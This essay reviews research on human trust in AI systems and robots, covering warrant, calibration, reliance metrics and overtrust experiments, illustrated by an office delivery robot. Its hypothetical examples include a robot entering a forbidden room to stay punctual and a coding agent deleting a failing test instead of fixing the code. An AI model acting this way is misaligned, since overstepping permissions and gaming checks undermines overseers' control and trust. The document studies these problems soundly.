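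On her first day, an overseer has not yet observed the robot and may trust it only because its manufacturer has a good reputation. Jacovi and colleagues call the question of whether such trust is warranted "ill-defined", so their theory excludes much of the trust that people place in machines. This exclusion seems unnecessary when reputation depends on performance. If the manufacturer's robots got worse, customers would complain, its reputation would decline, and the overseer would trust the robot less. Jacovi and colleagues already allow that a person can gain warranted trust indirectly, from an expert's opinion of a system. A reputation built on advertising is different because it would survive a decline in the robots' performance.

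### Capability and disposition

Jacovi and colleagues call a system trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of maintaining it. What a system can do and what it does differ little for a model that only sorts images, but they differ more for a robot that weighs goals against each other. Suppose the delivery robot's map marks the records room as forbidden and the robot can always find a permitted route, but its planner gives so much weight to punctuality that it cuts through the room whenever it is late. Taken literally, the definition makes this robot trustworthy, because it is able to keep the contract even though it regularly breaks it.

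This problem can arise without anyone intending a breach, so it would remain even if, as Jacovi and colleagues could reply, a developer's intentions show in what the system is capable of. A number in the system's planner is enough to make what it will do differ from what it can do. Similarly, a coding agent that deletes a failing test may be able to repair the code.

Disposition matters especially when a robot departs from expected behavior, because how the planner weighs time, distance and permission often determines where the robot goes. The broader sense of trustworthiness, how reliably a system keeps its contract, is more useful to an overseer because it covers both ability and disposition. Mehrotra and colleagues collected a similar definition, under which trust is appropriate when a person has justified beliefs that the trusted party has suitable dispositions.

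The three-step test also needs a version in which the engineer leaves the robot's abilities intact and increases the weight it gives to punctuality. An overseer who checked only whether parcels arrived on time would see an improvement and might trust the robot more.

### Judging how she formed her opinion

Another approach is to examine how a person formed her opinion of a system. Reliabilism, a theory in the philosophy of knowledge, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Because people seldom believe outright that a system is trustworthy, Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, applies the idea to credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. Ferrario describes a physician who is confident that a medical AI will not break down, because it has run for months without interruption,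 but who doubts its accuracy, because it has recently mislabelled some images.

A credence is vindicated if it equals the objective probability of the thing in question. To explain what the objective probability of being trustworthy could mean, Ferrario imagines many copies of one system and a minimum standard set by its designers. If a delivery robot of a certain model has an 80 per cent chance of meeting its standard today, then a credence of 0.80 that it is trustworthy is vindicated. (This is not the same as expecting 80 per cent of its deliveries to succeed.)

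Someone could arrive at 0.80 by a lucky guess, so justification requires more. Ferrario holds that a credence is justified if and only if it results from a reliable assessment process, meaning one that tends to produce a high proportion of credences satisfying

|c − r| ≤ ε

where c is the credence, r is the objective probability, and ε is the error one is willing to tolerate. One of his measures of a process's reliability gives each credence a score of 1 − |c − r|, takes the average, and divides it by 1 + ε.

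Suppose the chance that Nadia's and Ruth's robots met their standard was 0.90 before the engineer's alteration and 0.30 afterwards, and that the overseers' trust is a credence. With ε at zero, Nadia scores 0.90 before the alteration and 0.80 after it, an average of 0.85. Ruth scores 0.90 and 0.52, an average of 0.71. If the engineer had left the robots alone and neither overseer had changed her mind, the two overseers would have had equal scores.

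Ferrario's account and the causal definition differ here. Suppose a company buys only excellent robots, all with tidy screens. An employee who judges them by their screens will nearly always be right, so her assessment process is reliable and her confidence is justified, though it is still unwarranted by the causal definition. Whether her process is reliable depends on which circumstances one considers, since it would fail badly at a company that bought poor robots with the same screens. Ferrario concedes that his account shares the limitations of other theories of this type, and he does not try to remove them.

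His account better handles change over time. He assumes that a system becomes less trustworthy after its release as its surroundings change, and that the designers' estimate of its trustworthiness dates from when they last designed or redesigned it. He suggests experiments in which people use AI systems that stay stable, degrade slowly or degrade quickly, and receive different amounts of information about each system's history.

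Ferrario's account implies that when the robot departs from expected behavior, the overseer should ask how well her way of judging it has worked for departures. Checking whether parcels usually arrive may work well for assessing ordinary deliveries but poorly for left turns. The overseer also can't run thousands of tests while the robot is moving. Ferrario expects users to rely on certificates and other users' assessments, but these are unlikely to include any information about crates in this corridor.

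### Computational reliabilism and its critics

The philosopher Juan Durán attributes reliability to the computer system, whereas Ferrario attributes it to the user's assessment. Under computational reliabilism, the theory Durán and Nico Formanek set out in 2018, a person is justified in believing a computer's result if a reliable computational process produced it. In *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Durán argues that the person does not need to see inside the algorithm and can rely on external indicators, such as how robustly engineers built it, what scientific practice stands behind it, and whether the relevant communities have accepted it after debate. The theory allows occasional errors. *From understanding to justifying* applies it to forensic evidence and also allows low predictive accuracy, provided that the algorithm is reliable overall.

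Durán argues that high accuracy is not enough to warrant trust. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to distinguish criminals from non-criminals by their faces, using about 1,850 identity photographs. According to Durán, its accuracy was about 95 per cent. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which they took as evidence that the original result was genuine. Durán replies that facial features are no reason to believe that someone is a criminal, however accurately the network classifies the photographs.

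If the delivery robot is reliable by Durán's standards, the overseer is justified in believing that its left turn is sound, even though some of its turns will not be. That justification may be enough for planning a year's deliveries, but it does not help her decide whether to stop this delivery.

Ferrario, in *Through the Sands of Time*, objects that the theory risks being circular. Under the theory, a system's predictions are trustworthy because the system is reliable, and the system is reliable because it tends to make trustworthy predictions. An independent definition of trustworthiness would remove the circularity. A contract can supply one, because an overseer can check whether the robot entered a forbidden room without first deciding whether the robot is reliable.

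Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that the reliable process has to include the person, because she forms the belief. Their example is a robot whose display reads "door, 100%". An inexperienced user may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limitations will be more cautious. They also discuss a rescue robot that maps radiation for the police. The map is designed for solid sources, so an officer has to know that it may mislead him in a contaminated laboratory. Likewise, an engineer who knows about the lens may draw a sound conclusion from a message that the corridor is blocked, while a new overseer may draw a mistaken one.

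Schmidt and Blatt also ask how often a process must be right to count as reliable. At the least, it must produce more true beliefs than false ones. An overseer who believed that every departure was sound would meet that minimum, because she would be right 60 times out of 100. Schmidt and Blatt argue that the threshold should rise with the moral stakes. Some philosophers reply that the stakes affect only how a person should act, not what she is justified in believing. On either view, an overseer should demand more of a robot carrying medicine than of one carrying newspapers.

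Since most users cannot assess reliability themselves, Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. Developers would describe their main design choices and the problems they foresee to the certifiers, who would examine the users' training as well as the machine. A certificate would be most useful to the overseer if it covered what the robot does when its usual route is blocked.

### When to defer

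When the robot turns left although the overseer's map shows a clear corridor, she has to choose between her information and the robot's. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers when a person should defer to a system that has proved more reliable than she is in some field. Preemptionists hold that the system's output should replace her reasons, because mixing in her weaker judgment would make her wrong more often. Lange rejects this view for AI, and one of his worries is that users will assume an impressive system has already taken account of everything they know. The overseer makes this assumption if she thinks "it must have seen something."

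On Lange's view, she should treat the output as a weighty reason alongside her own reasons and defer to it by default. She should withhold or reconsider that deference if any of four conditions holds. These conditions apply to the left turn as follows.

| Reason to withhold deference | Example in the office |
|---|---|
| The matter lies outside the system's validated field. | Nobody has tested the robot on this floor. |
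| There are signs of bias or recurring errors. | The robot detected crates in an empty corridor twice last week. |
| A comparably reliable person or system disagrees. | A ceiling camera shows no crates. |
| The user has evidence that the system probably did not consider. | The caretaker has just told her that he locked the detour. |

The overseer should be careful with the last condition. Her map shows a clear corridor, but that only explains why the turn surprised her. If surprise alone were a reason to withhold deference, she would withhold it at every departure, including the 60 sound ones. She should treat the map as evidence against the turn only if she has reason to think the map is more up to date than the robot's sensors.

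Lange's procedure is closer to preemptionism than his definition suggests, because when none of the conditions applies, the user simply defers. But he thinks few current AI systems would qualify for such deference. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks, and some way for users to notice when one of the conditions applies. The delivery robot, with 40 failures in 100 departures, has a weak claim to be an authority on departures, whatever its record on the usual route.

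Lange is also writing about systems that mainly provide information, whereas the robot's left turn is an action. The overseer may reasonably defer to the robot about the crates and conclude that the corridor is blocked. She would still have to stop it at the door of the records room, because it doesn't have permission to enter even if the corridor is blocked.

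## Calibration, and why an average hides the departures

The overseer's records show that the delivery robot has succeeded in 95 per cent of all its deliveries but in only 60 per cent of its departures. If she judges the left turn by the first figure instead of the second, she will trust the robot far too much, even though she is basing her trust on its real performance.

### Overtrust and undertrust

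Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how trustworthy it is. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, gave an account of it that much later research follows. A person overtrusts a system if her trust exceeds what it can do, and she may then misuse it. Lee and See cite the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. A person undertrusts a system if her trust falls short of what it can do, and she may then leave it unused, as operators in some paper mills did when they rejected automated controllers. (Lee and See call undertrust "distrust", but someone can trust a system too little and still expect it to keep its commitments.)

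Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRIDIT*, express the mismatch as a signed gap. Their testbed is a chatbot with software that estimates, at each step of a conversation, the user's trust H and the system's trustworthiness M, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

Δ = H − M

A positive gap means overtrust and a negative gap means undertrust. Trust counts as calibrated when the gap is within a tolerance, which Ding and colleagues set at 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring.

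Suppose the overseer trusts the delivery robot at 0.95, its overall success rate, no matter what the robot is doing. The comparison below sets her trust against the robot's record, with a tolerance of 0.06.

| | Success rate | Her trust | Gap | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 deliveries | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | Calibrated |
| 900 on the expected route | 0.99 | 0.95 | −0.04 | Calibrated |
| 100 departures | 0.60 | 0.95 | +0.35 | Overtrust |

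Her trust matches the average exactly. The overtrust appears only when someone looks at the departures separately.

The testbed had a similar problem. Ding and colleagues needed a value for M before each conversation began, and used 0.925, the underlying language model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The participants' initial trust ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, so the software classified all 15 of them as undertrusting from the start. Ding and colleagues concluded that the score measured the model's general ability rather than its ability at the task, and that the starting value should come from the same class of task. By that reasoning, an overseer judging a departure should take the starting value from the system's performance in departures.

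### Resolution and specificity

An overseer's trust can be calibrated on average even if she ignores everything that makes one delivery riskier than another, so Lee and See add two further properties. One is resolution, which is how much trust changes when capability changes. If she trusts the robot at 0.95 on the usual route and 0.90 on departures, her trust falls by only 5 points while the success rate falls by 39. A colleague who trusts it at 0.79 and 0.40 is too pessimistic in both cases, but her resolution is excellent because her trust also falls by 39 points, and she could correct her error by adding 20 points to both estimates.

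Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or occasion. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each part or mode of a system according to how well it works. With high temporal specificity, her trust follows changes from one moment to the next, such as a lens getting dirty. The overseer who applies 0.95 to everything has neither kind of specificity.

People who are generally ready to trust can still have good resolution. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures in one condition, against 18.7 per cent for those who scored low. Trusting people may adjust better to what a machine can do, an explanation that Lee and See think deserves study. Resolution was poor in the testbed of Ding and colleagues, where estimated trust did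 not change after 16 of 25 events that lowered the system's score. This is weak evidence about people in general, because the study was small, and hidden observers introduced the faults and assigned the scores using unvalidated formulas.

Designers can also build low specificity into a system. In the *Trust-Aware Planning* model of Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, the robot gains a single overall level of trust by following expected plans, and that trust then allows it to follow surprising ones. This is harmless as long as the robot's information is correct. In the office, 890 successes on the usual route would allow the robot to leave that route, although they are weak evidence of how well it does elsewhere.

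### Calibrated trust without warrant

Calibration compares a person's trust rating with the system's success rate, whereas warrant depends on whether the system's trustworthiness causes the trust. In the test with altered maps, Ruth's trust stayed near 0.80 while her robot's success rate dropped from 95 to 60 per cent. If the engineer had made a milder change that lowered the rate only to 78 per cent, Ruth's final rating of 0.78 would have been perfectly calibrated, even though she had taken almost no notice of how well the robot worked.

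Repeated calibration checks make such accidents less likely, but they do not rule out unwarranted trust. Someone who judges robots by how tidy their screens are could pass every check if the better robots also had tidier screens.

### When to let the robot continue

Even a perfectly calibrated overseer needs to know how much trust is enough. Suppose a successful departure is worth g to her and a failed one costs her L. Stopping the robot is worth s, because someone can then carry the parcel by hand, though it will arrive late. If p is the chance that the departure succeeds, letting the robot continue is worth, on average,

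p·g − (1 − p)·L

She should let it continue if this exceeds s. Collecting the terms in p gives p·(g + L) > s + L, and therefore

p > (s + L) / (g + L)

With g = 100, s = 50 and L = 200, the threshold is 250/300, or about 83 per cent. An overseer who uses the robot's overall record of 95 per cent will let it continue, expecting 85 points (95 − 10). If she uses its record on departures, which is 60 per cent, she will expect to lose 20 points (60 − 80) by letting it continue, so she will stop it and take a certain 50.

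Over the 1,000 deliveries, an overseer who never stopped the robot would have earned 85,000 points, and one who stopped it at every departure would have earned 92,000. The robot's overall success rate does not show this difference. Even if all 100 departures had failed, that rate would still have been 89 per cent, so an overseer who applied the rule to the overall record would have let the robot leave the route.

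The threshold depends on the parcel. If a lost newspaper loses only 10 points, the threshold drops to 55 per cent and the overseer should let the robot proceed. If nobody is available to carry the parcel by hand, stopping is worth nothing and the threshold is 67 per cent, which the departures still do not reach. The tolerance in the CRiDiT testbed, by contrast, determines when a mismatch is worth correcting. Ding and colleagues set the strictest tolerance for legal tasks, where they thought the risk was highest, yet those tasks crossed it least often because the gaps there were smaller.

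Sixty per cent is also only a starting figure. It is the overseer's estimate before she takes account of anything particular about this turn.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

In many experiments, participants see an AI system's recommendation and then make their own decision. Researchers count how often the two agree, and usually call reliance appropriate if a person accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. By that standard, an overseer who stopped all 100 departures relied too little in 60 cases, although each stop was the right decision given what she knew.

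Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that the usual definition mixes up two kinds of error: following the system too often or too seldom, and following it about as often as one should but on the wrong occasions. This leads to contradictory diagnoses. When people working with an AI system do worse than the system would alone, they seem to rely on it too little, but the mistakes researchers find often come from accepting bad advice.

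Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the system when its recommendation differs from her own. When the two agree, her choice doesn't show whether she relied on the system. For the delivery robot, this definition excludes the 900 expected deliveries and leaves only the departures.

They then compare the person's average score, B, with what a perfectly rational decision-maker could achieve. The baseline is the best score available from a fixed policy, such as always following the system. The benchmark, R, is the best score available to someone who uses all the information in each case. The difference between them, Δ (not the trust gap above), is the most that case-by-case judgment can add. A further quantity, Rᵐ, is the best score possible for someone who follows the system exactly as often as this person does. The two kinds of loss are

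reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

For the robot's departures, stopping every time earns 50 points each, which is the baseline. An overseer who could recognise every sound departure would let 60 continue and stop 40, for an average of 80 points. Suppose a real overseer also lets 60 continue, but 10 of them fail. She earns 5,000 points from the 50 successes, loses 2,000 on the failures and gets 2,000 for the 40 she stops, an average of 50. Her reliance loss is zero, because she let the right number through. Her discrimination loss is 30/30, or 1, so her judgment has added nothing to a policy of stopping every time. (The comparison with 80 is generous to the idea of judgment. An overseer who sees only the robot's back may have no information that would let anyone beat 50.)

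Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made participants rely on the system too much. The reanalysis confirmed that participants relied on it more than was optimal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of their loss in performance came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues first estimated the benchmark in a way that tends to set it too high, but a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions. Persuading participants to trust the system less would therefore have helped little unless they also got better at choosing when to doubt its advice.

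Another common measure, expected calibration error, sorts cases into groups, finds the gap in each and averages the gaps by group size. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) uses it with groups based on the system's stated confidence. If the groups are instead expected deliveries and departures, the overseer who trusts the robot at 0.95 has an error of 0.9 × 0.039 + 0.1 × 0.35, or 0.07. The gap of 0.35 on departures contributes only half of that total, so sorting the cases does not help much if the researcher then averages the gaps.

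### Whether warnings and confidence scores help

A manufacturer might try to improve an overseer's calibration by telling her about the robot's limits before she starts. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this approach in October 2025 with 418 people in Britain, who judged an AI system's assessments of skin lesions. Each participant received one of five introductions. One showed that slightly rotating or blurring an image could greatly change the system's prediction. The others gave less information or only examples of confident or unconfident predictions. Each participant then rated 15 cases from one of five sets, which differed in how often the system was right.

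The warning about distortions had a statistically significant effect only on case-by-case ratings, for some measures of accuracy, and only compared with the group that saw no examples. Positive and negative examples made no detectable difference. Calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases, but participants never found out the correct diagnoses, so they had little to learn from.

The set of cases a person saw explained about 31 per cent of the variation in the calibration of case-by-case trust, and the introduction added about 3 per cent. Ventura and colleagues suggest that people noticed how good the predictions were. But the set explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in trust itself, so calibration may instead have varied because accuracy differed between the sets. If people trust every set at around 0.70, their trust will be close to the true accuracy of some sets and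 far from that of others.

Showing uncertainty with each answer has also had mixed results. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, scores for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words. Shading words made people agree with the model more. Scores for the whole answer or for each step made them less confident in their own answers, and the step-by-step scores also led them to do less independent checking. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The quality of the model's uncertainty estimates may be part of the reason, since the researchers deliberately did not select answers with good estimates.

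According to Mehrotra and colleagues, Bauhs and Cooke reported in 1994 that information about an expert system helped users judge its reliability but hardly affected their willingness to take its advice. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged wording lowered acceptance of AI answers without improving accuracy. In Guo and colleagues' terms, hedging changed the reliance level but not discrimination. A robot that displayed "I may be wrong" at every turn would probably make its overseer stop more departures, including sound ones.

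More specific information may do better. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that explanations citing particular evidence in a question increased appropriate switching between a person's answer and the AI's by 12 per cent. People's confidence in their own judgment also matters. In an exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants adopted the AI's answer 81.8 per cent of the time when they were least confident in their own first answer, and 35.9 per cent when they were most confident. An overseer who is sure of her map may therefore stop the robot mainly because of her own confidence.

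The clearest improvement came when people found out each time whether the system had been right. Li and Steyvers showed 200 participants a one-second animation of coloured dots, an AI's prediction of which colour had the most dots, and its confidence. The colours were equal in number, so participants could judge the prediction only by learning what the confidence score meant. The AI was right half the time. In one condition its scores were too high, in another too low, and in a third it was more confident when it was wrong.

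| AI's confidence | Accuracy in trials 1–10 | Accuracy in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers model the learning as a change in how a person translates the stated confidence c into a perceived chance v that the AI is right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · log(c / (1 − c))

The term b is her baseline trust, and w is how strongly she responds to the score. Someone who takes the score at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. After each trial, she adjusts both in proportion to her error. To correct for an overconfident system, she mostly needs to lower b, but to correct for a reversed one, she has to make w negative. In the reversed condition, 44 per cent of participants never learned to do this. In the other conditions, fewer than 15 per cent failed to learn.

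An overseer has a harder task. Only one delivery in ten is a departure, so she needs 500 deliveries to see 50 departures. She also gets no feedback on the ones she stops, because nobody finds out whether they would have succeeded. If she follows the stopping rule and stops every departure, her estimate will stay at 60 per cent even if the manufacturer has since fixed the robot. A left turn on its own also gives her no signal comparable to the one in the experiment, from which an ideal observer could have identified right and wrong predictions 97 per cent of the time.

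### When the right answer is unknown

All of these measures require someone to know whether the system was right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have extended calibration to problems where nobody knows this. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, with a storm approaching, who asks an AI tool which way to go. It correctly recommends the shorter path, but that path has no shelter, and she slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the tool's answer was well placed, but something other than the path's length mattered most.

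Benk and Sokol identify three assumptions behind calibration: someone can judge whether the system's output is correct, the standard of judgment stays the same, and the decision is fixed, with its goals and options already known. These assumptions hold in what decision theorists call small worlds, where a person can list the possible outcomes and could in principle learn their probabilities. In large worlds, people can't list every outcome or learn the probabilities, and the AI's advice may even change what they want. Benk and Sokol raise the same objection to Guo and colleagues' benchmark, which requires known payoffs and an agreed set of choices.

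Departures fit these assumptions less well than ordinary deliveries do. The robot may turn left because its model of the task differs from the overseer's, so the two may not be solving the same problem. The turn may also show her an option she had not considered, such as a service lift, and change her mind about which routes to permit. The stopping rule treats every failure as a loss of 200 points, whether the parcel is ten minutes late or the robot has driven through the personnel records.

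The best reply is that the contract can settle much of this in advance. The overseer has to know whether the parcel reached the right room and whether the robot broke a commitment on the way, but not which route was best. For the delivery robot, she can usually check both afterwards. She also doesn't need an exact figure for the loss from a failure. If the chance of success is 60 per cent, letting the robot continue is better than stopping it only if a failure would lose less than 25 points. If the chance is 95 per cent, continuing is better for any loss below 900 points. She can be very unsure how large the loss from a trip through the records room would be and still be confident that it would be more than 25 points.

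This reply works only to the extent that the contract is clear. If an AI agent is told to "improve how the office handles its post" and it cancels the morning delivery round, the people affected may never agree on whether that was a success. A success rate for such departures would depend on whom the researcher asked. Benk and Sokol claim that calibration is a poor general-purpose standard, not that trust is irrelevant, and they seem to be right about agents with open-ended tasks.

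Even with a clear contract, the overseer still needs to know how likely the robot is to succeed. The 60 per cent success rate comes from 100 past departures, and she can apply it to today's turn only if today's turn resembles them. If the robot has left the corridor because of a flood, and it has never encountered one before, she has no success rate to put into the rule. Benk and Sokol point out that people facing such uncertainty have strategies other than deciding whether to delegate, such as following a fixed rule or proceeding in small steps. For example, the overseer could let the robot go as far as the next door and then look again.

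## Trust produced by appearance and habit

Suppose the delivery robot has "Office Mail" painted on its side, and its overseer hasn't needed to look up from her other work for weeks. When it turns left, she may let it continue because it looks able to find its way around the building, or because she is used to letting it continue. Neither reason is evidence about whether crates are blocking the corridor.

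Appearance misleads users when they mistake features such as a humanlike body, a polished interface, a confident tone or an official role for signs of reliability. Habit works more slowly. Over a long run of uneventful use, users pay less and less attention until they approve whatever the system does.

*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) explains why appearance matters so much. People judge one another's competence and character quickly and from very little information, and irrelevant features such as good looks can mislead them. They form impressions of AI systems in much the same way. The paper also distinguishes between how trustworthy a person thinks a system is, her attitude of trust toward it, and what she then does. An experimenter who measures only one of these can easily draw the wrong conclusion, since people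 sometimes obey a robot they have just rated untrustworthy.

### Following a robot that has just failed

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged a fire to find out whether people would follow a robot after seeing it perform badly. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), 42 volunteers, most of them students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. For several, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down. The volunteers then closed the conference room door and read a magazine article while artificial smoke filled the corridor and set off an alarm. When they came out, the robot was pointing to an exit at the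 back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through.

*Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) reports that all 13 people whose robot had made no mistakes followed it, and that 27 of the 29 whose robot had failed followed it or stood by it. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. If two of the 42 people had refused for reasons unrelated to the robot's performance, both would have been in the larger group about 47 per cent of the time.

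The researchers had expected many more refusals because of their own online experiments, in which people chose whether to navigate a virtual maze with a robot guide and then chose again for a second maze. *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette and Wagner, 2015) reported a significant loss of trust after a single failure. The comparison below uses Wagner and colleagues' figures for people whose robot had failed, except for the 81 per cent, which covers everyone in the staged fire.

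| Setting | What people said about trust | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual maze with a bonus of up to $1 for speed | They trusted the robot less. | The decision to follow fell by 30%. |
| Virtual maze described as an emergency | Their trust fell about as much as their following. | The decision to follow fell by 50%. |
| Building filled with artificial smoke | 81% said that following the robot meant they trusted it. | 27 of 29 followed it or stood by it. |

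By the three-step test, much of the trust in the virtual emergency was warranted, because it fell when the robot failed. In the smoke, however, people's behaviour hardly depended on how the robot had performed a few minutes earlier. The maze results suggested that half of the 29 people, or about 14, would refuse, but only two did.

It is less clear that the people in the smoke trusted the robot. Many did not notice the exit sign and looked almost entirely at the robot, and Wagner and colleagues accept that someone who sees no alternative may not be making a decision about trust. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists more mundane explanations that the researchers also considered. The volunteers may have known they were in no danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow to complete the experiment.

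The volunteers may also have judged that a robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting can still know where the exits are. Finding a meeting room and leading an evacuation are different tasks, and failure at one is only weak evidence about the other. People did begin to question the robot when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, which supports this reading. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture, which is hard to explain as a careful judgment about what the robot could do.

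### Obeying odd requests

A home robot produced a similar result without smoke or alarms. Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, found that a robot's mistakes lowered people's opinion of its trustworthiness but did not substantially affect whether they did what it asked. A companion paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), describes the experiment. Each of 40 participants came to a house to have lunch with a supposed friend, who was out, and dealt with the friend's robot instead. For one group, the robot carried out some instructions incorrectly and sometimes drove the wrong way. It then asked all the participants to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and look up a recipe on the friend's laptop using a password it gave them. Twenty-seven of the 40 poured the juice into the plant.

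People's ratings therefore changed with the robot's reliability, but their obedience did not. Someone who doubts a robot and pours the juice anyway does not trust it in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, so strictly the experiment found unwarranted obedience rather than unwarranted trust. The distinction makes little practical difference to an overseer, because a robot she distrusts but fails to stop will still reach the records room.

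When Salem and colleagues asked for explanations, 26 of the 40 participants gave answers the researchers classed as "autopilot mode", such as having followed instructions without questioning them. But the participants cannot have been wholly on autopilot, because their willingness also depended on whether they could undo what the robot asked them to do. They seem to have considered the request but given little weight to whether the robot worked properly.

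A later experiment with a robot much more like the one in the office had a different outcome. *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) had students follow a delivery robot around a university library and drop off packages where it stopped. At one point it stopped in front of an emergency exit and played a sound. Nobody opened the door, even when the robot waited for a full minute. When it bumped into the door instead, all three people who saw this thought it was malfunctioning, and one ran back to say so.

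The robot never asked anyone to open the exit, so this is not a strict failure to replicate the earlier results. Some students said they had been unsure what it wanted, and in a separate test people understood that the robot wanted to go through a door only once it spoke. The result still suggests that people need a clear request before they go along with a robot, and that a conspicuous fault at the moment of decision can deter them. The left turn involves neither a request to the overseer nor a conspicuous fault.

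All these studies are weakened by the fact that volunteers know ethics boards do not let researchers put people in real danger. Eight of the 40 participants in the house explained their actions by mentioning the experiment, and others may have thought of it without saying so. Washburn and colleagues add that agreeing to a small request makes people more willing to agree to a larger one, and anyone who volunteers for a study has already agreed to something. These pressures probably exaggerate obedience. But real danger might not make people more careful, since Wagner and colleagues cite evidence that people in emergencies become very willing to accept directions. A building manager therefore can't learn from the staged fire what share of real evacuees would follow a broken robot.

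### Signs and bodies

Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, tested people who did not know they were in an experiment, which avoided the problem of willing volunteers. They placed a robot outside locked student residences at Harvard and had it ask passers-by to let it in. Signs at the doors told residents not to admit strangers, and less than a week earlier students had received an email about thieves who got in by following residents.

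Three of the 16 people who met the plain robot alone let it in. The researchers then gave the robot a box of cookies and the logo of an invented delivery company, and had it add that it was making a delivery. This time 16 of 21 people let it in. Groups were more likely than individuals to admit the plain robot, and 10 of 14 did. Some people said they had thought the robot might be carrying a bomb, and most of them had helped it anyway.

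This experiment reverses the three-step test. Booth and colleagues changed the robot's apparent role but not its actual trustworthiness, and people's behaviour changed a great deal, so the role was evidently a cause of the behaviour. The study does not show whether the same people would also have responded to a change in reliability, because the researchers never varied it.

The passers-by had some reason to respond as they did, because delivery robots usually have business inside buildings and unexplained robots usually do not. But a logo is good evidence that a robot is making a delivery only if the logo is hard to fake, and this one belonged to a company that did not exist. People can exploit the same weakness. Booth and colleagues mention undercover agents who tried to follow airport employees into restricted areas in 1999 and succeeded in 71 of 75 attempts.

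In the office, the risk extends beyond the overseer. If the delivery robot stops at the locked records room and announces that it is making a delivery, a passing colleague may well open the door and let it in, even though its permission settings haven't changed.

A robot's body and manner can have similar effects. In an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues, described by Wagner and colleagues, people threw books in the rubbish when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it gave the instruction over a video link. Waytz and colleagues, cited by Booth and colleagues, found that people expected a self-driving vehicle to perform more competently when it had more humanlike features. In earlier work, Salem and colleagues found that people liked a humanoid robot more when it sometimes made the wrong gestures, although the errors made it less reliable.

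A robot's performance also matters. Wagner and colleagues cite an analysis of 11 earlier studies by Hancock and colleagues, in which performance was more strongly associated with trust than any other factor. Appearance has the most influence when people have had no chance to observe how well a robot works, as with the passers-by at Harvard.

### Tone and length

A reader who can't check the content of a language model's answer may judge it by its style. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, asked people to estimate how likely it was that a model's answers were correct. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

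*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the three-step test, because the accuracy of the answers differed as well. Three hundred people without medical expertise rated answers to health questions. Doctors had written some of the answers and a language model had written the rest, and physicians had sorted the model's answers into more and less accurate groups. Participants rated the accurate AI answers higher than the doctors' answers, so accuracy seems to have had some influence. But they rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers and were inclined to follow them. Participants only read the advice, so this is a low-stakes test of what they would do about a real illness.

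Surveys can also understate how much AI advice influences people. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI advisers less than human advisers on moral questions, but changed their judgments by similar amounts after hearing from either.

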